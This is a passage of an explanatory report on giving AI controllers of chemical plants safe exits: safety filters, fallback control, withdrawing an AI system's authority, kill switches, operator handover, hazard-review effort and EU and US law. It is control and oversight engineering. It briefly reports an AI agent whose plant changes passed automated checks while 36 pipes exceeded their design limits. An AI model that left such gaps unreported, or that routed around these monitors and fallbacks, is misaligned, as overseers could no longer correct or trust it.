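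Stopping the AI system may not cancel commands it has already sent. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an opinion piece about business software, gives the example of a payment instruction already sent by an AI agent. It also reports advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to cut an agent's network links as well as stop its program. In a plant, a setpoint stays in force until something replaces it, and further commands may be waiting in a queue. The switch should therefore sit close to the valve, after the last place where a command can wait. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording how quickly a withdrawal of authority reaches the equipment, and testing this by withdrawing authority at random moments.

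### A ladder of responses

Disconnecting the AI system is not always necessary, and sometimes it is not enough. Engineers can arrange the possible responses as a ladder from the mildest to the most drastic:

| Response | What happens on the reactor | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the command | The AI system stays in control, but the feed rate cannot exceed a safe maximum | An AI system that is still roughly right, and a trustworthy estimate of unreacted heat |
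| Fallback control | The temperature loop takes over and the batch continues | Working instruments, valves and cooling, and a state inside the recoverable set |
| Controlled stop | The feed shuts, and cooling and stirring continue until the mixture is cold | Power, water and the right exit sequence for the current condition |
| Power removal | Springs shut the feed valve and open the cooling and cold-liquid valves | Correct spring positions, and cold liquid that flows by gravity |

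Removing the power is the most reliable response on a bench saw but the least complete one on the reactor, where the stirrer stops once its backup power runs out and the cold liquid then mixes poorly. The stop categories for machines also distinguish cutting the power from stopping under control.

#### Limiting or blending commands

Limiting the AI system's command disturbs production least. A safety filter passes a safe command through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command. Researchers disagree about whether filters prevent chatter, a rapid back-and-forth that wears out valves. Hobbs and colleagues say filters avoid the chatter that can occur when a monitor switches between two controllers. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a weakness of filters, because small fluctuations near a limit can turn the correction on and off repeatedly. Both can be right, since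 a filter that is smooth in theory can still chatter when its measurements are noisy.

Blending is another way to make the handover more gradual. The equipment receives a weighted average of the two controllers' commands, and the fallback controller's share grows as the equipment approaches a limit. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two sets of commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers a robot left around a pillar and the other steers it right, the average sends it straight into the pillar. A full switch is more abrupt, but engineers can verify it more easily.

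#### Moving down the ladder

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) describe a robot that follows a fixed sequence when no proposed action passes its safety checks. It tries to stop, then to back out the way it came, then to find a new plan, and finally it asks a person for help. Stopping can come first because they assume the robot can always brake safely within its operating envelope, but a reactor full of unreacted material has no equivalent of braking.

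The design also shows why a learned prediction should not be the final safeguard. In simulation, adding a learned model to fixed safety checks raised the robot's success rate by 7 percentage points over 600 trials. But the model still missed 14 percent of collisions, compared with 21 percent for the version it improved on, so the company's researchers do not let it approve any action that the fixed checks reject.

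Each response must start early enough that the next one can still succeed if it fails. On the reactor, the filter could begin to limit the feed at 83 °C, the fallback controller could take over at 85 °C, and the safety function could act at 90 °C, provided the plant has installed the faster supply of cold liquid. The plant should skip the earlier responses when there is no time to try them in turn. For example, if the cooling water stops, the flow meter has to trigger the safety function directly. The responses also must not depend on the same parts. A jammed cooling valve would defeat both the filter and the fallback controller, but not the supply of cold liquid.

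#### Returning control to the AI system

Once the danger has passed, the monitor can return control to the AI system immediately or wait for a separate release. An immediate return suits brief corrections, such as bringing a drifting robot back to its path. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is well inside the region where it is known to be stable. After a fault, or after the AI system's authority has been withdrawn, a person should have to approve the return, because a good temperature reading does not show that the AI system has improved.

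### Google and ENEOS

Two well-known systems that control cooling or valves without human approval fall back on conventional automation. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described one of them in a 2018 blog post, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, an AI system in the cloud chose new settings for the cooling equipment in several Google data centres. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The rest had to pass a check against safety constraints in the cloud, then a second check by the data centre's own control system.

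Operators of Google's cooling system could leave AI control at any time, and the local system would then return to its ordinary rules. It also switched automatically if the AI system broke a constraint, with measures to smooth the change. In the ladder's terms, Google had both command limits and fallback control, and the fallback did not depend on the cloud link. The post is Google's own account of a design from 2018, so it does not show what controls the company's cooling today.

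The Yokogawa controller at ENEOS Materials was still in routine use in 2026. Its fallback is the conventional control system, under which operators would probably have to control the column's two valves manually. This fallback therefore depends on people far more than Google's did. Relying on operators is probably less risky here than on the reactor, because a distillation column does not normally produce heat by reaction.

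The plant's four years without reported model-related problems are good evidence that the controller is reliable, but weaker evidence that the fallback is, because staff have presumably had little reason to use it.

### Handing over to a person

A person can take over safely only if they have enough time to understand what is happening. When the AI system wrongly closes the reactor's cooling valve, the operator has 3 minutes 20 seconds to notice the alarm, find the cause and start the switch to the safe state. An operator already watching the right screen might manage this, but one dealing with another reactor probably would not. The F-16 pilot received several warnings and could not respond to any of them.

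The fallback controller should take over first and keep the reactor stable until an operator accepts control. The operator needs to see the phase of the batch, how much heat the unreacted material could still release, the AI system's last few commands and the time left before the next automatic response. If nobody accepts control, the plant moves to a controlled stop.

Giving operators the skill to take over is harder than giving them the time. Anyone who joined the ENEOS control room in the past four years may never have adjusted the column's two valves by hand. Watching the AI system is poor preparation, because it moves both valves at once, which a person cannot do. Operators are also most likely to have to take over when something unusual has happened, when the task is hardest.

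#### When the valve jumps at the switch

Even a working fallback controller can disturb the process when it takes over. Suppose the AI system is holding the cooling valve 50 percent open, which removes the 300 kW of heat that the reaction releases. The fallback controller last ran the reactor early in the batch and still has 20 percent stored as its output. When control switches, the valve closes to 20 percent and cooling falls to 120 kW. The mixture then warms by more than a degree per minute until the fallback controller corrects the error.

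Many conventional controllers also add up past differences between the measured temperature and the target, which normally helps them remove small, lasting errors. But if the AI system holds the mixture at 81 °C for an hour while the disconnected fallback controller has a target of 80 °C, its sum keeps growing. The controller would open the valve much too far when it took over, and the mixture could become so cold that raw material built up.

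The usual remedy is *bumpless transfer*. While the AI system is in control, the fallback controller continuously copies the actual valve position and adjusts its stored sum to match. When the fallback controller takes over, it starts from 50 percent and moves gradually towards its own target.

Bumpless transfer relies on the last valve position being reasonable, which it usually is when someone withdraws the AI system's authority during normal operation. If the AI system has just closed the cooling valve by mistake, bumpless transfer would start from the closed position and delay cooling. Engineers therefore need to match the type of transfer to the trigger, using a gradual change when authority is withdrawn and an immediate move to full cooling when there is a hazard. If a fault is suspected during feeding, full cooling is safer, as long as the feed shuts at the same time so that raw material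 doesn't build up in the mixture as it cools.

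## What the work takes in people, hours and testing

Someone has to design, build and test each part of the handover, from the flow meter on the cooling water to the fallback controller that copies the valve position. For a plant like the example reactor, this takes people from several disciplines. Some of the work has to be repeated for as long as an AI system runs the equipment.

### Seven stages

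| Stage | Result | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering drawings and procedures | Documents that match the plant | Process engineer, maintenance technician, operators |
| Review meetings | A list of operating conditions with exit sequences | Study leader, process, control, safety and AI engineers, operator |
| Specification | Requirements for the safety functions and the fallback controller | Safety and process engineers |
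| Building the logic | Programs for the safety functions, monitor and fallback controller | Control and safety engineers, AI engineer for the connection to the AI system |
| Factory and site tests | Evidence that each exit sequence works | All the engineers, technicians, operators |
| Operator training | People on every shift who can take over | Operators, trainer, process engineer |
| Upkeep | Equipment and documents that stay correct | Technicians, safety and AI engineers |

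Most of these stages apply to any safety instrumented system. Kenexis describes a similar sequence, from hazard analysis to management of change, which is the formal review of a modification before a plant puts it into service. According to the IET, AI components need extra activities in design, implementation, testing and validation.

The first stage is easy to underestimate. A chemical plant's main reference documents are its piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show the pipes, valves and instruments. Schweidtmann (2026) writes in *ChemE-as-Code* that people still create these diagrams largely by hand and rarely record which other documents depend on them. A change in one place can therefore make figures elsewhere wrong without anyone noticing. For example, the reactor's diagram might show a cooling valve that springs open when it loses power, when a technician has since replaced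 it with one that springs shut. Every exit sequence that relies on the spring to open the valve would then stop the cooling. To find such errors, somebody has to walk through the plant and check each valve against the diagram.

### Why the engineers cannot stand in for one another

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) divides competence in safety engineering into five parts: knowledge of the system, knowledge of the standards, experience of how equipment really fails, understanding of the setting, and judgement of risk. Some engineers become strong in several of these over a long career, but Siddique argues that a company cannot plan its work around finding them.

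The team needs all of them to work out, for example, what happens if the AI system stops while raw material is flowing into the reactor.

- The process engineer knows that the mixture may still release 450 MJ of heat.
- The control engineer knows whether the cooling valve holds its position or moves when the signal disappears.
- The safety engineer knows whether the overheating trip shares any part with the equipment that has just failed.
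- The AI engineer knows whether the system will send an old command when it restarts.
- The operator knows that the feed valve sticks in cold weather.

If the AI engineer answered in place of the process engineer, the team might accept a controller that holds the reactor at exactly 80 °C but leaves it with no spare cooling. The conventional disciplines cannot easily replace one another either. Kenexis warns that understanding the risk of a chemical process is typically outside the "comfort zone" of people who design safety instrumented systems.

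### How long the reviews take

The operating conditions of the reactor fall into 12 groups, each with its own exit sequence. As an illustrative estimate, six people spend four hours on each group:

12 groups × 6 people × 4 hours = 288 person-hours

The meetings take 48 hours, or eight days at six hours a day, before anyone writes or tests any logic. The six people attending are the study leader, the four engineers and an operator. A scribe who only keeps the record would add 48 person-hours.

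Published durations give a rough check, though they are mostly for HAZOPs of conventional plants, in which the team works through one section, or node, at a time. *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops* (Turner, 2018) describes a review for an offshore oil and gas development that covered 24 nodes and 71 drawings in about 58 hours, or 2 hours 25 minutes per node. Twelve people attended full time, which alone took nearly 700 person-hours, and another 15 attended parts of the review. Turner also cites five timed studies from *Conducting HAZOPs in continuous chemical processes* (Dunjó, Vílchez and colleagues, 2011), which averaged about three hours per node and about six hours for the first node.

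Consultants also use rules of thumb. Petro Solutions' *Rules of Thumb for HAZOP Study Time Estimation* recommends planning two to three nodes a day for a continuous plant, but only one or two steps a day for a batch procedure. It also gives an older British formula that allows three hours for each large piece of equipment, plus three hours overall.

The table applies these figures to the reactor. Each group of conditions counts as one node or one batch step, and the vessel, feed pump, cooling pump and cold-liquid tank count as four large pieces of equipment.

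| Basis | Meeting hours | Person-hours for six people |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment formula, four items | 15 | 90 |
| Turner's average, 12 nodes | 29 | 174 |
| Dunjó and colleagues' average, 12 nodes | 39 | 234 |
| Illustrative estimate, 12 groups | 48 | 288 |
| The Petro Solutions' batch rate, 12 steps | 36–72 | 216–432 |

The equipment formula gives the lowest figure because the reactor has only one vessel, however many phases it goes through. The batch rate matches the reactor most closely, and the estimate falls within the range that rate gives, but the rate is a consultancy's planning rule. None of these figures comes from a review of AI-controlled equipment, where the team has to ask more questions about each condition.

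The review also has to be written up after the meetings. DOE's *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004), a handbook from the US Department of Energy, reprints estimates from 1992 of how long this takes the leader and scribe. A small system needs one to three days of meetings and two to six days of writing, and a large process needs one to four weeks of meetings and two to six weeks of writing. By these estimates, the write-up takes one and a half to two times as long as the meetings. At that rate, the leader and scribe would need 12 to 16 days to write up the reactor's eight days of meetings, which adds roughly 190 to 260 person-hours. Modern software has probably reduced this, but the write-up could still nearly double the estimate.

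Comparable public figures for specification, programming and testing are hard to find and would depend heavily on how much of the safety equipment a plant already has.

### Testing the exit sequences

Testing starts in simulation, where engineers can overheat the reactor as many times as they need. The factory test comes before installation and feeds the real controllers signals from a simulated reactor. The site test then checks the wiring, instruments and valves in the plant.

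#### Injecting faults

In fault injection, engineers cause failures on purpose and watch how the equipment responds. On the reactor, they could freeze the thermometer's reading at 80 °C, jam the cooling valve, stop the AI system from sending anything, or make it send a feed rate that looks reasonable but is too high for the amount of unreacted material. The last test is especially useful because a watchdog would not detect that failure.

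Testing ten faults in each of the 12 groups takes 120 runs. Ten faults form 45 pairs, so testing every pair in every group takes another 540. Few plants could do all 660 runs on real equipment, but a simulator can finish them overnight.

#### Withdrawing authority at random

The random withdrawals of authority that Gill-Lakhowal recommends also test whether the equipment follows the approved exit plan, so the engineers have to write down beforehand what should happen. If someone withdraws authority during feeding, for example, the fallback controller might have to take over within a second, keep both valves steady, finish the feeding step and then shut the feed.

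The testers record the phase, the order and timing of the steps, the final valve positions and the highest temperature. The test fails if the reactor ends up cold and safe only because an operator happened to shut the feed. Gill-Lakhowal also advises plants to document who approved the exit and what authority the system had at each point.

Engineers can use a rule from statistics to decide how many tests to run. If *n* random tests all succeed, they can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To show that fewer than 1 percent of withdrawals go wrong, they need about 300 tests without a failure. That would take ten hours in simulation at two minutes per test, or ten months on the real reactor at one test a day.

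Random tests can still miss a brief weakness. Suppose that every ten minutes the AI system raises the feed and then, five seconds later, the cooling. A random withdrawal has a 1 in 120 chance of falling between the two commands. The chance that 100 random tests all miss the gap is:

(119 ÷ 120)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 43 percent

So engineers also need to test moments they already suspect are risky, such as the middle of a two-part command, a change of phase or a restart of the AI system.

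#### Trials on the real plant

Simulations can be too optimistic, as the delivery-robot experiment showed, so some trials have to take place on the plant itself.

The engineers can first test the system with water in the reactor instead of the reacting mixture. This shows whether the valves close in 10 seconds and whether 2,300 kg of liquid flows in by gravity, but not how well the cold liquid mixes with a thick, reacting material.

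The next trial can use a real batch early in feeding, when the unreacted material in the vessel can release only 100 MJ of heat. If the exit sequence fails and the cooling stops, the mixture warms only from 80 to 90 °C, provided the feed closes. A technician should therefore stand ready to close a separate feed valve by hand.

These trials reduce production. Withdrawing the AI system's authority may only slow a batch, but adding the cold liquid spoils it. Plants also need time to compare the AI system with their operators, as ENEOS did for about six months.

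Trials during an ordinary shift also give the operators practice. They should know that there may be a test, but not when. Every shift should have a trial, because the first real withdrawal could just as easily happen at night.

Testing continues after the plant starts up because valves and sensors get slower or fail unnoticed. Kenexis lists poor test methods and badly chosen test intervals among the causes of many past losses in the process industries.

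### What to repeat after a change

Training the same program on new data produces a different AI controller. The IET therefore recommends that plants track the data, the AI algorithm and any third-party code as carefully as they track hardware and conventional software. Plants also need to store the version of the controller they tested, so that staff can tell which version the test results apply to.

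How much work the plant has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What the engineers have to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model, same operating envelope | Simulated fault and withdrawal tests, and a check of how often the model reaches the envelope's limits |
| Wider operating envelope | Review, specification and tests for the added conditions |
| New valve or thermometer | Timing calculation and site test for each exit sequence that uses it |
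| New recipe or higher production | Heat and timing calculations, followed by every exit sequence they affect |

Retraining the model does not normally require new tests of the safety functions, provided those functions use their own instruments and valves. But engineers still have to check for changes in the model's behavior. They can do this by comparing the old and new versions on the same simulated batches. If the process reaches the trip point more often or has less spare cooling under the new version, the team has to review the affected conditions again. If a plant retrains its model every month, it makes sense to automate these comparisons.

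Changes to the process can matter more than changes to the model. Suppose the plant raises production by 20 percent, so that the reaction releases 360 kW at 80 °C instead of 300 kW. The earlier calculation, in which the heat release doubles every 10 °C, gave three minutes between the 90 °C trip and the 110 °C limit. Everything now happens 20 percent faster:

180 seconds ÷ 1.2 = 150 seconds

If the cold liquid takes effect in two minutes instead of four, the response takes 161 seconds instead of 281. Before the change, the temperature trip had 19 seconds to spare. After the change, it is 11 seconds too late, even though nobody has altered the AI system or the safety function.

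Software does not reliably catch such effects. Schweidtmann asked an AI agent to raise the capacity of a computer-designed ammonia plant by 20 percent. In 49 minutes, the agent changed 128 of the 161 files that another AI session had expected the increase to affect. Automated checks then found no errors, but the agent had not resized any equipment, and it calculated that 36 pipes now exceeded their design flow speeds. The agent reported this problem, but someone who looked only at the error count would have missed it.

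### Ways to reduce the labour

Cutting hours can also reduce safety. Turner reports that an annual study of large losses in the oil and gas industry linked dips in the oil price to more major incidents a few years later. The study's publisher suspected that cuts to safety engineering were the cause, but did not prove it. The safest ways to save hours are therefore to have fewer conditions to analyse or to reuse work that someone has already done well.

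#### Reusing what the plant already has

Gill-Lakhowal points out that a plant may already have suitable exits defined by its PackML and ISA-88 states, the positions its valves take when they lose power, and its existing safety functions. The plant still has to check which conditions those exits cover. On the reactor, an existing overheating trip that shuts the feed and opens the cooling would cover feeding with full cooling, but not feeding without cooling or a restart with unreacted material in the vessel.

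The team can check this by comparing the existing functions with the 12 exit sequences and marking the gaps. This takes less time than designing each response from scratch, but someone still has to confirm that the existing functions respond in time to the mistakes an AI system could make.

#### Narrowing the operating envelope

The reactor's team can reduce the hours further by limiting the conditions in which the AI system works. Under the envelope described earlier, it acts only during feeding and finishing with full cooling. The cooling can still fail while the AI system is in control, so the team has to examine three of the 12 groups (full, reduced and no cooling) with the AI system in mind. This takes 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 person-hours instead of 288.

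The other nine groups then involve only conventional automation. This saves 216 hours if the plant already has tested exit sequences for them. If it has never written any down, the plant still has to do that work, though not because of the AI system. It also has to build the interlock that enforces the envelope, and it gives up any gains the AI system could have made during heating or start-up.

#### Supplier templates

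A supplier that has connected its AI system to 20 similar reactors can provide standard exit sequences and test plans. A company with ten identical reactors can develop its own by reviewing one reactor fully, then reviewing only the differences in the others and anything the reactors share, such as a tank of cold liquid.

Schweidtmann warns that an error in a shared rule or template could spread to many designs at once. If the standard sequence stops the stirrer too early, it does so in every plant that uses it. At a minimum, each plant should replace the template's heat, timing and valve data with its own and run the tests again.

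#### Language models that draft the review

Language models can now draft a hazard review quickly and cheaply. Liang and Sin used them to produce about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (2026). In Schweidtmann's ammonia project, AI agents developed a preliminary plant design for 224 US dollars in computing fees, including about 12 dollars for the HAZOP.

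Checking the draft takes much longer than writing it. If six people spent five minutes checking each of 200 rows, the review would take 100 person-hours. Liang and Sin expect the engineers' effort to shift towards review.

A draft can also resemble an expert's wording and still describe events that could not happen. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86 percent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios they wrote were valid. The models also strongly favoured procedures as safeguards, such as telling an operator to check something, which would be poor protection on a reactor that may leave the operator three minutes to act.

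Lee and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best available. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it is hard to say how many fewer because Liang and Sin found few real industrial HAZOPs to compare drafts with.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on sets of sensor readings. The models almost always noticed a single reading above its limit, but they consistently failed to give a precautionary warning when several readings were high together and each was still below its limit. This weakness matters for safe states because the reactor can be in such a condition. At 88 °C with 240 MJ of unreacted heat, it would exceed 110 °C if the cooling failed, although neither number looks alarming alone. Iqbal tested older and smaller models, and the task was to judge readings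 rather than draft a review, so the result is a reason to test for this weakness, not proof that every model has it.

Automated checks on the draft help only with mistakes that someone anticipated. Schweidtmann had an AI session that had not seen the checking rules plant 12 faults in the ammonia design. The checks identified four, including a safety trip that shared its instrument with the ordinary control loop. They did not flag a valve that the session had changed to open on failure instead of closing. On the reactor's feed line, that change would keep raw material flowing during a power cut.

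Analyses of commands have similar problems. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the STPA analyses produced by ChatGPT and Gemini when the models were used alone. The drafting tool can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) lists details leaking in from another plant's analysis and lost links between hazards and safeguards, which make gaps harder for reviewers to find.

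In a more encouraging study, *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025), experts corrected ChatGPT's risk analyses of machinery as it worked. The final analyses fully agreed with the reference answers in four cases, and the process saved time. However, agreement after an expert's corrections does not show what the model would have found without them. Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* reports that, in one small manufacturing case, a structured workflow reduced the experts' effort but produced a less complete list of hazards than experts did by themselves.

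Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI draft spend most of their time looking for errors in it and too little looking for what it leaves out. He estimates that this checking takes 60 to 70 percent of their time, but he has not measured it. He suggests that engineers do their own analysis first and then ask the model what they missed, or that they work separately from the model and then compare results. For the reactor, the six people would still hold their 48 hours of meetings, but the model might add conditions they had missed.

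This order of work improves the review but saves little meeting time. Siddique mentions that some vendors and consultants claim to cut certification effort by 60 to 80 percent. Independent evidence does not support such a figure for hazard analysis, and most AI tools for HAZOPs are still concepts, prototypes or small pilots, according to *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026).

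The write-up is a better place to save hours. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, used GPT-4o to draft the chapter of a nuclear safety document that describes the plant in general terms. Experts at Idaho National Laboratory accepted the chapter as a first draft and expected such tools to halve the effort, although they did not measure this. Halving the time spent on the reactor's write-up would save the plant about 95 to 130 person-hours. The engineers would make the decisions before the model started writing, and they could check its text against their record of the meetings.

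## Who is obliged to define the safe states

The reviews, tests and training take hundreds of hours, and the law only partly settles who has to do them. EU machinery law and US process safety law both require much of what a list of safe states contains, although neither requires a list by that name. The EU law places the duty mainly on whoever makes or modifies a machine, while the US law places it on the employer who runs the process.

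### Four companies and one reactor

Suppose one company built the example reactor, a second supplied the AI system, a third connected that system to the valves, and a fourth operates the plant. Each has part of the information needed to define a safe state. The builder knows which position the valves move to when they lose power, and the AI supplier knows when its model tends to fail. The integrator knows what happens to the commands when the connection is lost, and the operator knows how much heat each recipe can release.

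Each company can also reasonably assume that another has defined the safe states. The builder designed the reactor for conventional control. The AI supplier sells a product that improves output and relies on the plant's existing safety functions. The integrator delivers what its contract lists. The operator bought a reactor with a CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares that it meets EU requirements, and may not realise that the declaration predates the AI system.

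CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and the integrator, partly to avoid confusion about responsibility after an incident. Such an agreement matters because the law does not always name one responsible company.

### What EU machinery law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and binds companies directly in every member state. It requires the manufacturer to assess a machine's risks and design the machine accordingly. A machine is roughly a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive. The reactor's motor-driven stirrer fits this description. If the vessel holds pressure, the EU's separate law on pressure equipment also applies.

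The Regulation's clauses on control systems do not use the term "safe state", but several of them require one in effect:

- *Faults*: a fault in the hardware or logic of the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- *Lost power or connection*: neither the interruption nor the return of the power supply or network may create a hazard. If the reactor's AI system runs in the cloud, the manufacturer has to plan for the moment the connection drops and the moment it comes back.
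- *Modes*: a machine whose modes need different protective measures must have a selector that locks in each position, or another way to restrict certain functions to certain operators.
- *Emergency stops*: the device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A machine does not need one if it would not lessen the risk.

The clause on emergency stops leaves room for a button that shuts the reactor's feed and opens the cooling instead of cutting all power.

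The Regulation has further rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which use machine learning to change how they act. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how that behaviour is expected to develop. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Learning must not change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. For the reactor, this comes close to a legal requirement for an operating envelope within which the AI system could learn better feed rates without being able to change the limits.

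An independent body has to assess self-evolving systems only if they perform safety functions. An AI system that sets the reactor's feed and cooling, while conventional systems perform the safety functions, would not normally need this assessment. The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so companies can disagree about whether the term covers a model that stops learning before delivery.

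### Adding an AI controller to an old machine

A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affects. Software changes can count. A modification is substantial if it meets three conditions:

- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The danger requires either new protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

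Suppose the plant adds an AI system to a reactor that has run under conventional control for 15 years. The review finds that the AI system could let enough unreacted material build up to release 450 MJ of heat, while the mixture stays at 80 °C. The engineers add a trip on the cooling-water flow and reprogram the safety system to use it. If machinery law covers the unit, the change meets all three conditions, and whoever made the change must assess the modified equipment and declare, on their sole responsibility, that the equipment complies.

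If the review had found the existing safety functions sufficient, the modification would not be substantial and nobody would become the manufacturer. In practice, a plant that examines the AI system carefully may therefore take on a heavy legal duty that a plant with a cursory review may believe it doesn't have. The legal test is whether the danger *requires* new protection, so an authority could still find after an accident that the plant with the cursory review had broken the law. Employers also have separate duties under workplace law to provide safe equipment. Neither rule guarantees that anyone defines the safe states before the AI system starts.

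The Regulation does not specify whether the plant or the integrator "carries out" a modification when the integrator installs what the plant has ordered. If the AI supplier later retrains the model remotely, the supplier could also count as the one carrying out a modification. The contract should name the company responsible for the installation and for each later update. Updates that the original manufacturer planned are not substantial modifications, but the manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover them.

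The AI supplier may have few duties of its own under this law. The European Union treats separately sold software as a safety component only if it is meant to perform a safety function, so a program meant to raise production does not qualify.

### The AI Act after the changes of 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, reserves its strictest product rules for "high-risk" systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these rules and removed machinery from most of the Act's direct reach. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect three days later. The main dates are now:

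| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and pressure equipment |
| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI within the Machinery Regulation |

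The European Commission has to write the new machinery requirements, which must reflect the AI Act's main technical requirements for high-risk systems. Under the human oversight requirement, a person must be able, where appropriate, to interrupt the AI system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state". Halting the AI system does not make the equipment it controls safe, so the Commission should make clear that the equipment has to reach a safe state too.

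Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply. If no such standards are available, manufacturers must still assess the risks using current technical standards, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The firm adds that manufacturers must also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

#### Is the reactor's AI system a safety component?

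Whether the AI-specific rules apply depends partly on whether the AI system is a safety component. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation is not a safety component, but an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, whatever its commercial purpose.

The text does not settle which side the reactor's AI system falls on. Its purpose is to make more product, but a wrong command could overheat the vessel. The supplier could argue that the separate safety functions would catch the mistake, so a failure of the AI system alone would endanger nobody. A regulator could reply that safety functions sometimes fail and that a bad AI controller makes the plant rely on them more often.

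A safety component counts as high-risk under the product rules only if the product also needs an independent assessment. Most machinery does not need one, so the new requirements may not apply at all to an AI controller like the reactor's. The Machinery Regulation's general clauses on faults, lost connections and stops would still apply to the machine.

#### Information about how the AI system fails

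The Omnibus requires an AI supplier to share more information when another company turns the supplier's system into a high-risk one. The supplier must disclose known limitations and failure modes and provide technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

The reactor's engineers would need such information to decide what should trigger an exit sequence. But the duty no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the European Union did not require the Commission to carry it over. Machine makers and plants should therefore demand the information in their contracts.

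### US rules on operating limits and emergency shutdown

In the United States, OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, makes the employer responsible through its process safety management standard. The standard requires written operating procedures for initial start-up, normal and temporary operation, emergency and normal shutdown, and restart after an emergency shutdown. The procedures must state which conditions require an emergency shutdown and assign the shutdown to qualified operators.

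The employer also has to record safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow. The procedures must explain what happens if the process leaves its operating limits and how operators can correct or avoid this. For the reactor, an entry could state that above 110 °C the vessel may burst, and that operators must shut the feed and open the cooling well before it reaches that temperature.

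These rules come closer to requiring the table of exit sequences than EU machinery law does, but they leave gaps. For example, the standard does not name cleaning in its list of operating phases, and it has no rule specifically for withdrawing an AI system's authority when no hazard is present. A plant could therefore have an approved emergency shutdown procedure but no plan for an AI system whose approval has expired.

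The standard dates from 1992 and does not mention AI, but its management-of-change rules cover changes to a process's technology, equipment and procedures. Connecting an AI system to the valves would almost certainly count. Before using the system, the employer would have to consider its effect on safety, update the procedures and train the staff concerned. The US Environmental Protection Agency has similar rules to protect people outside the plant.

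Whether the OSHA standard applies depends on the chemical and its quantity. The threshold for flammable liquids and gases is 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg), so the reactor's 5,000 kg mixture would exceed it if the mixture met the definition of flammable. A mixture that is neither flammable nor on OSHA's list of hazardous chemicals can fall outside the standard even if it can undergo a runaway reaction.

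The same OSHA rule can give voluntary engineering standards legal force, because it requires employers to document that their equipment follows recognised and generally accepted good engineering practice. A plant that ignored IEC 61511 would need to explain why its own approach was good practice.

### Voluntary guidance and an unfinished specification

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published joint guidance that covers AI failures more directly than the binding rules but creates no legal requirements. They ask owners to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to define when to use it, for example when the AI system's output falls below a required level of performance or safety.

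The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, so each plant has to choose its own. For the reactor, one could be the operating envelope's 85 °C limit. Another could be a difference of more than 30 MJ, lasting a minute, between the AI system's estimate of unreacted heat and a separate calculation.

The agencies also ask owners to add the AI system's failure states to their existing safety procedures and incident plans, including how staff can bypass or replace the system. The reactor's incident plan would then cover cases where the AI system sends nothing, sends wrong commands or may be under an intruder's control. The agencies do not define the physical state that equipment should reach in each case, and they note that each sector has its own safety states and procedures.

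Some of the advice would bind a supplier if the plant wrote it into a contract. CISA and its partners recommend that suppliers explain how AI is built into their products and disclose any sign that the AI could act inappropriately. The contract should also give the operator control over when to disable AI features. A large refining company can probably insist on such terms, but a small plant may have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

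ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned series on functional safety and AI, will be a more technical reference. It builds on the earlier report TR 5469. Experts in both fields are drafting it together, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* published by BSI, the British standards body. Like TR 5469, the series also covers conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment.

Part 2 of the series will provide guidance and part 3 examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft at ISO/IEC in April 2026, so its contents could change. Even when the series is finished, a technical specification will bind a plant only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires the plant to follow it.

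### How much the law should prescribe

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that duties should be binding because standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. It also argues that responsibility must stay with those who design a new technology, and warns that a narrower definition of a safety component could remove systems such as AI-supported braking from the high-risk category.

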